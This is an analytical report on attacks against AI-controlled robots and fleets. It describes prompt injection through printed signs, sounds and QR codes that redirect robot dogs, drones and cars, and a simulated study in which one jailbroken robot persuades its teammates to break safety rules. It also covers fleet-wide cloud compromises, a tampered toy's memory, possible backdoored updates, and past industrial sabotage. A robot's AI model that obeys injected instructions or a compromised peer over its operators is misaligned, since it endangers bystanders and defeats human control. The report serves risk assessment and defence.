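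BT6 sorts the failures into three classes. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's content effectively replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it saw or heard earlier. The third class is especially worrying because the robot may not respond properly to a spoken "stop" even after someone has removed the attacker's sign.

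The team also examined the Go2's software and found a skill named for attacking people, along with a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. According to BT6, giving the robot a certain combination of roles could turn off object detection. If an injected instruction can trigger these, it can also disable safety functions. In the same examination, the team found several ordinary security flaws of the kind that allow a takeover, but the sound and QR-code attacks didn't depend on them.

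Antipov's headline refers to the robot attacking a person, but the article reports no injury and doesn't describe the robot hitting anyone. The demonstration is good evidence that content near a real robot can change how it moves, but the article gives no success rates, so little can be inferred about how often this would work.

### What moved, and who was nearby

| Test | What changed | People nearby |
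|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, street photographs and simulated images | The model's decision | Only in the images |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone flights | A simulated drone's landing place | None |
| Burbano and colleagues, printed signs | The model's decision for a real robot car | None |
| Dorzhiev, labels | A simulated robot's destination | None |
| BT6, sounds and QR code | A real robot dog's behaviour | The QR code's instruction was aimed at a person |

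The case that matters most is a real robot moving dangerously near a person. Only BT6's demonstration comes close to that, and it includes no numbers. The measured rates come from simulations and from decisions that no real robot carried out around people. The models with measured rates are also small or fairly old, and none is as capable as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Why an attacker would bother with a sign

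Someone close enough to attack a robot this way could often do the damage directly, as Steinberg and Gal acknowledged about false warnings. For example, a guest could put the cup in the bin themselves instead of getting the robot to do it.

The objection is convincing when the attacker and the victim are in the same room, but weaker when the robot can go where the attacker can't. A person on a roof can't reach up and steer a drone, and the sender of a parcel can't walk into the house and open a cupboard.

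An attacker can also stick a sign to a wall on Monday and be in another city when a robot reads it on Thursday. They don't have to log in, so no account connects them to what happens. SecurityWeek compares hidden instructions for software agents to a "watering hole" attack, in which the attacker compromises a place the victims visit and waits. One sign in a hotel corridor could likewise reach every robot that passes.

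Delay also limits the attacker, who can't choose who is standing nearby when the robot arrives or correct the robot if it gets stuck. A sign is also physical evidence. A cleaner may take it down and hand it to the police, and a security camera may have filmed the person who put it up. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and erase the message afterwards, but somebody would then have to come back for the display or stay connected to it, making the attacker less anonymous.

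Poor lighting, changes in angle and bad weather hinder these attacks less than one might expect. The printed signs worked in poor light. A simulated rain filter reduced GPT-4o's error rate on police cars from 91% to 80% and left its landing errors about the same. InternVL's errors rose, which may only reflect how much its answers vary. The angle matters more if the attacker prepares for a single view. Signs designed for one image misled GPT-4o in 84% of cases on that image but only 48% on new ones, compared with 71% for signs designed to work on many images.

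Differences between models are a more serious obstacle. The same style of label succeeded every time with one model and never with another, and an attacker often won't know which model a passing robot uses. This makes an attack on one particular robot unreliable, but it matters less to an attacker who leaves a sign in a busy place and doesn't care which robot follows it.

### Robots that still have to read signs

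A robot that ignored all writing would be immune to attacks that use written instructions, but it would also ignore useful warnings, such as a wet paint sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic using signs. They also doubt that robots could accept signs only from trusted people, except in closed settings such as a home. On a public street, a robot may need to follow a sign held by a stranger.

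They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its task and surroundings. Ordinary software can do part of this. While the robot is fetching a cup, the software could block every skill that fetching doesn't require, so a card about the bin would have no effect even if the model followed it. This doesn't help when the harmful choice is a normal part of the task, as it is for the drone, which has to land on some roof. The drone needs a separate check that the roof is clear, for example with a sensor that measures the shape of the surface and can't detect writing on it.

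## How many robots one attack can reach

A sign in a corridor affects only the robots that pass it, while someone who breaks into a maker's server may reach every robot connected to it. A rough measure of what is at stake is exposure:

*E* = *N* × *h* × *s*.

Here *N* is the number of robots in use, *h* is the hours per year each one operates near people, and *s* is the share of the robots that a single attack can reach. The result is in robot-hours near people per year. It doesn't account for how badly each robot could hurt someone, so a million hours near robot vacuums and a million hours beside factory arms give the same result, though the arms are far more dangerous.

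### Robots in use

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the most widely used robot counts. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Many industrial robots work behind fences, and most follow conventional programs.

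Homes have far more robots than factories. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR press release, gives 2025 sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for households, and almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of which move goods. The IFR counted sales from 238 suppliers and didn't extrapolate to the whole industry, so actual sales were probably higher. Roborock (2026), citing the market tracker IDC, says it shipped 5.8 million cleaning robots in 2025, which is more than the number of robots in use in all the world's factories.

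Four-legged robots are much rarer. The Chinese research firm GGII estimated that Unitree sold about 23,700 in 2024, roughly 70% of the world total.

The table shows four estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, which disagree. IDC's figure comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and the other three come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
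|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | More than 30,000 |

The IFR's own count is much lower, at about 7,000 for all of 2025, partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 cm. That excludes the Unitree G1, one of the best-selling models. The most recent figures are from Counterpoint, which counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

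Forecasts for humanoid robot shipments are much higher than deliveries so far. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If the bank counts humanoids as Counterpoint does, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months of 2026 to reach that year's estimate, more than three times as many as in the three months before. 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that UBTech, a Chinese maker, delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half but has raised its full-year target for one product line to 5,000.

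Few of these humanoids are in homes. In the same Counterpoint data, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, 19% to retail and guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, which leaves at most about 3% for everything else, including homes. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's general secretary, told Reuters that carmakers' trials involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots" in their plants.

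However, the mix is changing in a way that raises *h*. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. A humanoid in a theme park may pass thousands of bystanders in a day, compared with the few trained people it would meet in a laboratory.

### An example of exposure

Suppose each of Roborock's 5.8 million robots cleans for half an hour a day while someone is at home. That is about 180 hours a year per robot, or about 1.06 billion robot-hours across all of them. Suppose also that each of the 38,000 humanoids works near people for eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Even on this generous assumption, they would work 76 million robot-hours a year, about a fourteenth as many.

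These totals assume that one attack can reach every robot. An attacker in a shop using a Bluetooth exploit might reach two humanoids, which makes *s* about 0.00005. An attack through a flaw in one maker's cloud service could reach far more. Counterpoint puts AgiBot's share of first-half humanoid shipments at 43% and Unitree's at 31%. If AgiBot had the same share of the 38,000, an attack that reached all of its robots would expose about 33 million robot-hours. The real number would be smaller, because some robots are switched off, offline or running different software.

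### Robots that fail together

In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share a model, key, server or update. Such failures can make the worst year far worse without changing the average number of failures.

Take 10,000 robots, each with a one in 1,000 chance of compromise per year. The expected number of compromised robots is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

whether or not the robots share a weakness. If the failures are independent, the yearly total stays close to 10, and falls between 4 and 17 in about 97% of years. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, there are no compromised robots in 999 years out of 1,000, and 10,000 in the remaining year.

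Real fleets fall in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. The model divides each unit's failure probability *p* into a shared part β*p*, which affects all units at once, and an independent part (1 − β)*p*.

| β, the shared fraction of risk | Average number compromised in a year without a shared failure | Chance per year that the whole fleet fails |
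|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The long-run average is about 10 in every row. A small β still matters a great deal when one robot backs up another. The chance that two particular robots are both compromised in a year is one in a million if their failures are independent. A β of 0.1 raises that chance a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

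The model was designed for equipment that fails by accident, but attackers choose their targets. A flaw that gives access to 10,000 robots is worth more effort to an attacker than one that gives access to a single robot, so *p* may rise as a fleet grows. Past records can also mislead, because a fleet that has gone five years without a break-in may have excellent security or may have the same undiscovered flaw in every robot.

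### Why numbers matter: the Manhattan model

Compromising 10,000 robots would often do more than 1,000 times as much harm as compromising ten, and in those cases a fleet-wide failure would be worse on average than scattered ones. A repair company that can deal with ten broken care robots over a year could not deal with 10,000 on the same morning. If, for illustration, harm grew with the square of the number of robots compromised in a year, the average yearly harm would be about 900 times greater with one shared flaw than with independent failures.

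*Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models attackers who make connected cars stop in Manhattan traffic. A stopped car blocks one lane, and traffic can steer around it unless other stopped cars block the remaining lanes. If each lane of a two-lane street is blocked independently, doubling the chance that a lane is blocked quadruples the chance that the street is closed. As more streets close, the grid breaks into disconnected pieces, a process physicists study using percolation theory.

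In the model, stopping 20% of cars at random during rush hour left Manhattan drivers able to move around a few blocks but unable to cross the city. Stopping 10% was enough to slow ambulances and fire engines badly. Attackers would only need to stop the cars, not aim them at anyone or control them with any skill.

This was a model of traffic and involved no robots or language models. But the same reasoning could apply to delivery robots on pavements or in hospital corridors, because forty stopped robots may block a patient's way to surgery, while a single one is only a nuisance. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing cars among separate networks, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't control enough cars to stop the city's traffic.

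### Does variety help?

Computer security specialists have long argued for variety. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six others warned that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows had created a monoculture, a population so uniform that one flaw could affect most of it. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended the idea to decisions. They proved that employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm can make worse choices overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. When the algorithm misjudges an applicant, every employer makes the same mistake.

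The humanoid market is fairly concentrated. Based on Counterpoint's first-half market shares, two randomly chosen new humanoids have about a 29% chance of coming from the same maker. Different brands may also run the same AI model or use the same supplier's radio module, so counting brands can understate how much the robots have in common.

Variety doesn't by itself lower the average number of compromised robots. Suppose the 10,000 robots come from ten makers, each with 1,000 robots and an independent one in 1,000 chance each year that a flaw compromises all of them. The expected number is still 10. The chance that at least one maker's robots are compromised rises from 0.1% to about 1% a year, while the chance that all 10,000 are compromised in the same year falls almost to zero. This helps a city worried about gridlock, but it increases the risk from an attacker who needs only one robot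 and doesn't care which, because that attacker now has ten products to search for a flaw. Small makers may also have weaker security teams, which would raise the average.

### Energize Lab and DJI: shared cloud services

Researchers have found flaws that gave one person access to thousands of robots at once. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes The Verge's investigation of Eiliko, a talking toy that uses a language model. Researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. When a reporter bought an Eiliko and spoke to it, Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

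Azdoufal could also change what a robot did. With access to the reporter's Eiliko, he rewrote its stored memory and changed how its language model responded. The toy called the reporter by the wrong name, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some of the model's safeguards kept working, and the toy still warned against getting into a stranger's car.

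Azdoufal says an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once. This is plausible because the access to conversations covered the whole fleet, but the demonstrated change affected only one robot. An Eiliko is a small toy, so the harm would come from what it says. A child who believes it could suffer badly, but a malicious chatbot could do the same kind of harm.

Azdoufal had found a similar problem in DJI's Romo robot vacuum. He was building an app to control his own Romo when about 7,000 of them, in at least 24 countries, responded to it (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*). The flaw exposed live video, microphone audio and maps of people's homes. DJI's service apparently failed to keep one owner's robots separate from everyone else's.

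In both cases, the robots shared a cloud service, so *s* was close to 1 for the affected product. The attacker didn't have to visit any of the homes or break into the robots one by one. The fixed Bluetooth keys in Unitree's robots were also a shared weakness, but to use them an attacker had to be near a robot or have a hijacked robot pass the attack on.

### From one robot to its team

Robots that work together offer another route, because one robot can pass an attack to the next. If each compromised robot compromises *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, a single break-in leads to

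1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

compromised robots on average. That is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the attack can keep spreading until it runs out of robots within reach. Nobody has measured *R* for robots in ordinary use.

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how an attack spreads between robots through conversation. In their simulation, a language model controlled each robot, and the robots coordinated by messaging one another in ordinary language. The attacker could talk to only one robot and had no access to its software. The attacker tried to jailbreak that robot so that it would persuade the others to take unsafe actions.

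The teams each had one of three jobs: warehouse robots had to patrol without leaving their zones, hospital robots had to avoid misusing their cameras, and an escort had to keep a robot with dangerous cargo away from restricted areas. The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The first robot directly triggered 320 of them, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (61.5%). In 86 events, the attack had passed through at least five steps.

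The researchers also gave each model a security score out of 100 for resisting harmful requests, and compared it with "infectiousness", a score from 0 to 1 that measures how far the other robots went in breaking the rules. Violations that arrived through several robots count for more. The table shows the warehouse results.

| Model | Security score | Infectiousness | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
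| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 0.69 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 77 | 0.52 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

Two models with perfect security scores still spread the attack widely. A model that refuses a stranger's harmful request may accept the same request from a teammate, because a robot team can't work unless its members generally trust one another's messages. Testing each robot alone would miss this weakness.

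An infectiousness of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the robots were compromised, and it isn't an estimate of *R*. The study's stealth score is the share of all messages that the robots sent to each other rather than received from the attacker. An outbreak with hundreds of messages between robots would therefore score as very stealthy, even though a supervisor reading them might notice it at once. Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, on models that are no longer the newest.

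The attack also depends on robots taking instructions from each other in free text. A warehouse could let robots exchange only fixed-format data, such as positions and battery levels, and have separate software enforce each robot's zone. That software would keep a robot in its zone regardless of how its model interpreted a message to leave.

### Has a shared AI model failed across a fleet?

None of these cases shows an AI model itself failing across a fleet of real robots. Energize Lab comes closest, since the robot's language model repeated false claims, but the model was responding to a memory that an outsider had altered through the company's cloud service. The DJI flaw concerned access to data. In the team study, the models' judgement did fail, but only in simulation. Its results for each model also can't show whether a team running several different models would have resisted better.

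Robots with the same model still probably share its weaknesses. In Dorzhiev's tests, whether a wording worked depended on the model. Someone who found a wording that worked on one robot could probably use it on others with the same model, if those robots ran similar software and instructions. Each robot's camera would view a sign from a different place, so a shared weakness might affect most of a fleet but not all of it.

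An attacker who finds a weakness shared by many robots still needs a way to reach each one. To use the same jailbreak on 10,000 robots, someone has to get the words to each of them, by speaking to them, putting up signs or breaking into a service that forwards text. A shared server is worse in this respect, because an attacker who breaks into it can reach every robot connected to it. A tampered model update would also be worse, since the maker's own system would deliver a hidden backdoor to every robot.

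General-purpose models could make this kind of sharing more common. If robots from five companies send requests to the same model, a change that weakens its refusals affects all five companies' robots, even if the companies share no server or key. In the beta-factor model, splitting purchases among those companies would lower β less than a buyer might expect.

### The case for central control

The maker can repair every robot through the same connection that lets an attacker reach them all, which is a serious objection to treating linked fleets as simply more dangerous. DJI fixed the Romo flaw with automatic patches, so owners didn't have to know about it. Unitree corrected its cloud service without G1 owners having to do anything. A robot that never goes online avoids such flaws, but it may keep an old Bluetooth flaw indefinitely if its owner never installs the fix.

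Suppose 10,000 robots depend on their owners for updates, many owners forget, and each robot independently has a one in 100 chance of being compromised each year. On average, 100 robots are compromised a year. Now suppose central updates cut that chance to one in 1,000, but any successful attack compromises every robot. The average falls to 10 a year, with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing the whole fleet at once. Central updates are clearly better if each compromised robot does modest, separate harm, but they may be worse if 10,000 robots acting together could do something catastrophic.

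How much a patch helps also depends on how quickly the attack does harm. Someone who secretly watches homes through robot vacuums does more harm every week, so a patch within a day prevents most of it. But if an attacker orders every robot to drive forward at once, any collisions would be over within seconds, and a patch would come too late.

The benefits of central control also depend on the maker taking action. TechSpot reports that Energize Lab wouldn't answer questions about the Eiliko flaw. If a company ignores warnings or goes out of business, its customers still face the risks but get few of the benefits.

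The update system can spread one fault to many robots at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was an accident, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. An attacker who stole a robot maker's update key could cause similar damage on purpose and also lock the maker out of the robots.

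Makers can limit this by releasing updates in stages. If 100 of the 10,000 robots install an update a day before the others, a bad update affects only those 100, provided someone notices the problem in time. The robots have to enforce the delay, since an intruder who controls the server could otherwise skip it. The delay also makes the other 9,900 robots wait a day for an urgent repair.

A command to halt doesn't need the same delay. A maker could give each robot a separate channel that can bring it to a safe stop but can't move it elsewhere or change its software. Someone who stole the key to that channel could disable the whole fleet, which would be serious in a hospital, but couldn't use the key to drive the robots into people.

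## What earlier attacks on machines did

An attacker who can reach thousands of robots may not want to hurt anyone with them. People have interfered with machines over radio links and networks for more than 25 years, which provides some evidence of how often digital attacks lead to physical harm.

### Attacks by individuals

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, began to fail, and their alarms stopped reporting. The attacker was Vitek Boden, who had spent about two years as site supervisor for the contractor that installed the pumps' radio control system. He had resigned, and the local council had then refused to hire him. Abrams and Weiss describe in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* how he drove around the area on at least 46 occasions with stolen radio equipment and a computer, sending commands to the pumping stations.

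About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and marine life died. Staff first blamed installation errors. Then an engineer gave pumping station 14 a new identification number, so any message that still used the old number had to be false. A judge sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes. Australia's ABC News reported that intruders shouted racist insults at a family in Minnesota through one vacuum and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Ecovacs said the intruders had used passwords stolen from other services. They needed far less knowledge than Boden, because the vacuum's app let its user drive the robot, watch through its camera and speak through its loudspeaker.

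### Attacks by states and unidentified groups

Security researchers discovered the malicious program Stuxnet in 2010. Its target was probably Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Hemsley and Fisher's *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (2018), it spread through USB drives and local networks, and shut itself down on any system without the exact software and equipment it was written for. On a matching system, it changed the code that ran the machines and sent false readings to the operators' screens so that everything appeared normal. Some believe it damaged up to a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

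*Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (BSI, 2014), a report by Germany's federal office for information security, describes an attack on an unnamed steel mill. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the mill's office network, then worked their way into the production network. Control components and whole systems failed more and more often, until the staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage. In *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (2014), Lee, Assante and Conway say they believe the damage was intentional, and note that the German agency is the only source for the story and that the attackers' identity and motive are unknown.

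In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published what looked like security-camera footage from one of the plants, in which workers leave the area before a machine spills molten steel and a fire starts. The group said it had taken care to protect people, and the company said the attack had not damaged production. It is unclear how the group gained control of the machine. Many observers suspect Israel, but nobody has confirmed who was responsible.

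Attacks on electricity grids have affected far more people. In December 2015, attackers shut off 30 substations in Ukraine and left about 230,000 people without power for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia. Hemsley and Fisher describe the techniques as unsophisticated, since the attackers opened the circuit breakers manually through remote-control software.

### Triton and the last line of defence

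The malware known as Triton or Trisis matters most for robots because it targeted equipment meant to keep people safe when everything else has failed. A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures at the levels its operators have chosen. A separate safety controller shuts off the heat or flow if it detects a dangerous value, whatever the ordinary system is doing. A safety function on a robot does the same job as this controller.

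According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute and others broke into a foreign refinery between May and September 2017. Prosecutors allege that they designed the Triton malware to stop the refinery's safety system from working while it appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby. But the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reports that the US sanctioned the institute in 2020.

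*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that the controller's three processors ran the same logic and voted on each output. The controller removed any processor whose output differed from that of the other two. Voting protects very well against random faults, which rarely affect two processors at once. It protects much less against an attacker who loads the same harmful logic into all three, because their outputs will then match.

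A key switch on the controller could have prevented the change. With the switch in the "run" position, nobody could alter the logic over the network, but the refinery had left it in "program". A robot could have a similar switch, so that someone would have to stand beside it to raise its speed limit.

Disabling a safety controller can hurt people only if the refinery also enters a dangerous state and no physical backup, such as a relief valve, prevents the damage. Dragos considered a shutdown much more likely than an explosion, because almost any noticeable change to the safety system would make operators stop the plant. Causing an explosion would take detailed knowledge of that particular refinery, probably more than an intruder could get through the network alone.

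Attackers face fewer of these difficulties with robots. If a robot's speed limits and obstacle stop run on the same computer as its movement software, an attacker who takes over that computer can both make the robot move dangerously and disable its protections. No two refineries are alike, but an attacker can buy a robot of the same model as the target and practise on it.

### Demonstrations by researchers

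In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) showed that an attacker could remotely control parts of a Jeep Cherokee by getting in through its entertainment system. In a demonstration for Wired magazine, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*.

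Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Associated Press' *Feds* (2016) reports that Sprint, the company's wireless provider, also closed a communications port left open by mistake. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a summary of the US road-safety regulator's inquiry, covers 30 reports in which owners suspected hacking. Three described stalled engines and one sudden acceleration, but most concerned things like the radio or air conditioning. The regulator could not confirm hacking in any of them. Owners or the company submitted 26 of the 30 after Wired published its article, so publicity probably prompted many of them.

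In the same year, researchers at the University of Washington attacked Raven II, a surgical research robot that a surgeon could operate from a distance. While volunteers used the robot to move small rubber blocks, the researchers intercepted the commands on the network between operator and robot and delayed, dropped or altered them. They could also take control of the robot, or trigger its automatic stop so often that nobody could use it. During an operation, misusing this safety function could endanger the patient.

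In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro studied a factory arm made by ABB. Flaws in its controller let them change the settings that kept its movements accurate, which could produce defective parts or damage the arm. They also described how an attacker could falsify the status shown to the operator. As with Stuxnet, the danger is that a person trusts a false display. Here, the operator might step close to an arm that seems to be switched off.

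### How many people the attacks injured

None of these attacks or demonstrations has led to a reported injury. The table compares who might have been hurt and what changed afterwards.

| Case | Attacker | People within reach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage, 2000 | Individual | Residents and visitors near the spills | Technicians corrected the pumps, and police arrested Boden |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Probably states | Plant staff | Microsoft repaired the Windows flaws |
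| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Unknown | Steelworkers | Not published |
| Triton, 2017 | State employee and others, according to US prosecutors | Refinery staff and anyone nearby | Key switch in "run" mode; newer controllers have stronger login checks |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Group with suspected state links | Steelworkers, who had moved away | Not published |
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Unknown, probably individuals | Families and pets | Ecovacs promised a security update |
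| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Researchers | Driver who had agreed to take part, other road users | Blocked port and recall |
| Surgical robot, 2015 | Researchers | No patient | Researchers recommended encryption |
| Factory arm, 2017 | Researchers | Laboratory staff | ABB repaired the flaws |

Lee and colleagues partly credit the steel mill's physical safety systems for the lack of injuries there. Workers could have died, as several did when a blast furnace exploded by accident in Port Talbot, Wales, in 2001.

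Six of the nine cases were real attacks, which is too few to show that such attacks are safe. If each attack had an independent chance *p* of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries in six attacks would be (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 39%. Even this range is only a rough guide, because the six cases are famous and not a random sample.

They also can't establish that no attack on a robot has ever injured anyone. Victims often keep attacks quiet. The German agency cites a study in which companies reported only 5% of industrial espionage incidents to the police or prosecutors. An attack can also pass for an accident, as Boden's did at first. Conversely, Hemsley and Fisher describe a 2008 pipeline explosion in Turkey that many reports blamed on hackers, although later investigation pointed to a physical attack.

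In the conference talk *Research Only?*, Savage says that researchers have spent fifteen years finding serious flaws in cars, including several ways to control brakes and steering remotely, yet there is little evidence of criminals or anyone else carrying out similar attacks.

### Attackers usually want something else

The reassuring interpretation is that most people who can break into machines have little reason to hurt anyone with them. In 2013, attackers stole a login from the company that maintained the heating and ventilation at Target, an American chain of shops. They used it to put card-stealing software on cash registers, which exposed about 40 million card accounts, whereas overheating the shops would have earned them nothing.

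Spies have similar reasons for restraint. In a campaign called Night Dragon, attackers broke into energy companies and copied documents about oil and gas fields. Hemsley and Fisher think the attackers could just as easily have used the same tools to take over the screens that operators use to run equipment. Doing so would have revealed their presence and lost them their source of information.

But some intruders may be waiting. The Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers and others infected more than 17,000 devices, including controllers in energy companies, giving Russia the ability to do damage when it chose. The lack of sabotage so far is therefore partly a political decision, which a war could reverse.

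Physical sabotage has also usually required specialised knowledge. The German agency stresses that the steel mill's attackers understood both computer security and the mill's industrial controls and production processes. At Maroochy, witnesses testified that the attacker probably knew the system better than the council's technical staff did. In a 2016 case, intruders altered the chemicals in a water company's treatment system, and Verizon's investigators thought the intruders could have seriously harmed the community with a little more time and knowledge.

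These explanations fit the record well. Making sabotage easier will change little if attackers don't want to injure people, but it could change a great deal if they have lacked the knowledge.

### Why robots may be different

The more worrying interpretation is that lack of knowledge was the main barrier and AI is lowering it. AI models can already help people without robotics training program a robot, and can find flaws in software. An attacker may soon not need the two years' experience that Boden had with the system.

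Attacking a robot also takes less specialised knowledge than attacking a refinery. Causing an explosion at a refinery requires an understanding of the chemistry, but an attacker can make a humanoid hit somebody using controls that its maker designed to be easy. Similarly, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid succeeded with simple techniques because the operators' own software could open the breakers.

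AI-driven robots also work closer to people. Stuxnet damaged machines inside an enrichment plant, but Ma and colleagues describe AI-driven machines moving into city streets, hospitals and homes. Someone may be within the robot's reach almost every time an intruder gets in.

Cars are the best evidence against this interpretation. They are heavy, fast and usually near people, and many are connected to the internet, yet attackers have rarely targeted their brakes or steering. Being close to people is evidently not enough to attract attacks. But taking over the Jeep required two experts, so we can't infer from cars what would happen if almost anyone could do it.

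The Ecovacs case comes closer to testing that, because the intruders needed little more than a password. Some of them used the robots to frighten and insult strangers, with no obvious way to profit. They may have been pranksters who would not have turned violent, or they may have done the worst they could with a robot vacuum. A humanoid would have given them many more options.

### Evidence that could settle the question

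The reassuring interpretation would gain support if attacks on robots became common but intruders still mainly stole data or demanded ransoms. It would gain more if a cheap, strong robot was common in homes and had a well-known flaw for years, yet attracted no violent attacks. That would be a much better test than cars, because it would distinguish a lack of motive from a lack of skill.

The worrying interpretation would be more plausible if someone with no engineering background used an AI model to make a robot move dangerously near people. Investigators could look for evidence of this in the attacker's conversations with the model, if its provider kept them. A steady rise in harassment like the Ecovacs incidents, involving stronger robots each year, would also be a warning, even if no one had yet been hurt.

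Researchers would need to compare injuries with the hours robots spend near people, because a growing fleet could produce more injuries without becoming more dangerous per hour. The previous section's generous estimate for humanoids was 76 million hours a year. Even if careful monitoring found no injuries from attacks in those hours, the usual 95% limit would allow a true rate as high as about one per 25 million hours. At that rate, the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America expects makers to ship in 2030 would be involved in about 95 such injuries a year if each robot worked the same hours as in the earlier estimate.

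Good monitoring would also have to establish whether a person or an AI model was controlling the robot. After the kick in Xinjiang, nobody could say which it was. If robots don't keep reliable records, investigators may count attacks as malfunctions, and the number of known attack injuries could stay at zero even if attacks were injuring people.

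## What product safety and cybersecurity law requires

Nobody identified the attackers in several of the cases above, so someone injured by a hijacked robot may realistically be able to sue only its maker, seller or owner. Safety and cybersecurity law sets out what these parties must do to prevent attacks, and liability law determines who pays for any injuries.

The European Union has the most detailed rules, but many of them don't apply yet. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

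| EU rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements for products | 11 December 2027 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

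### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that had no explicit cybersecurity requirement. It requires "protection against corruption", where corruption means unwanted changes to a machine's software, data or signals. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a danger. The manufacturer must identify the software and data the machine needs to operate safely, and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence when someone changes its software.

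A related requirement is that control systems must withstand malicious attempts by third parties if the maker could reasonably foresee them. A robot that let anyone in Bluetooth range run programs on it, as Unitree's did in 2025, would probably fail both.

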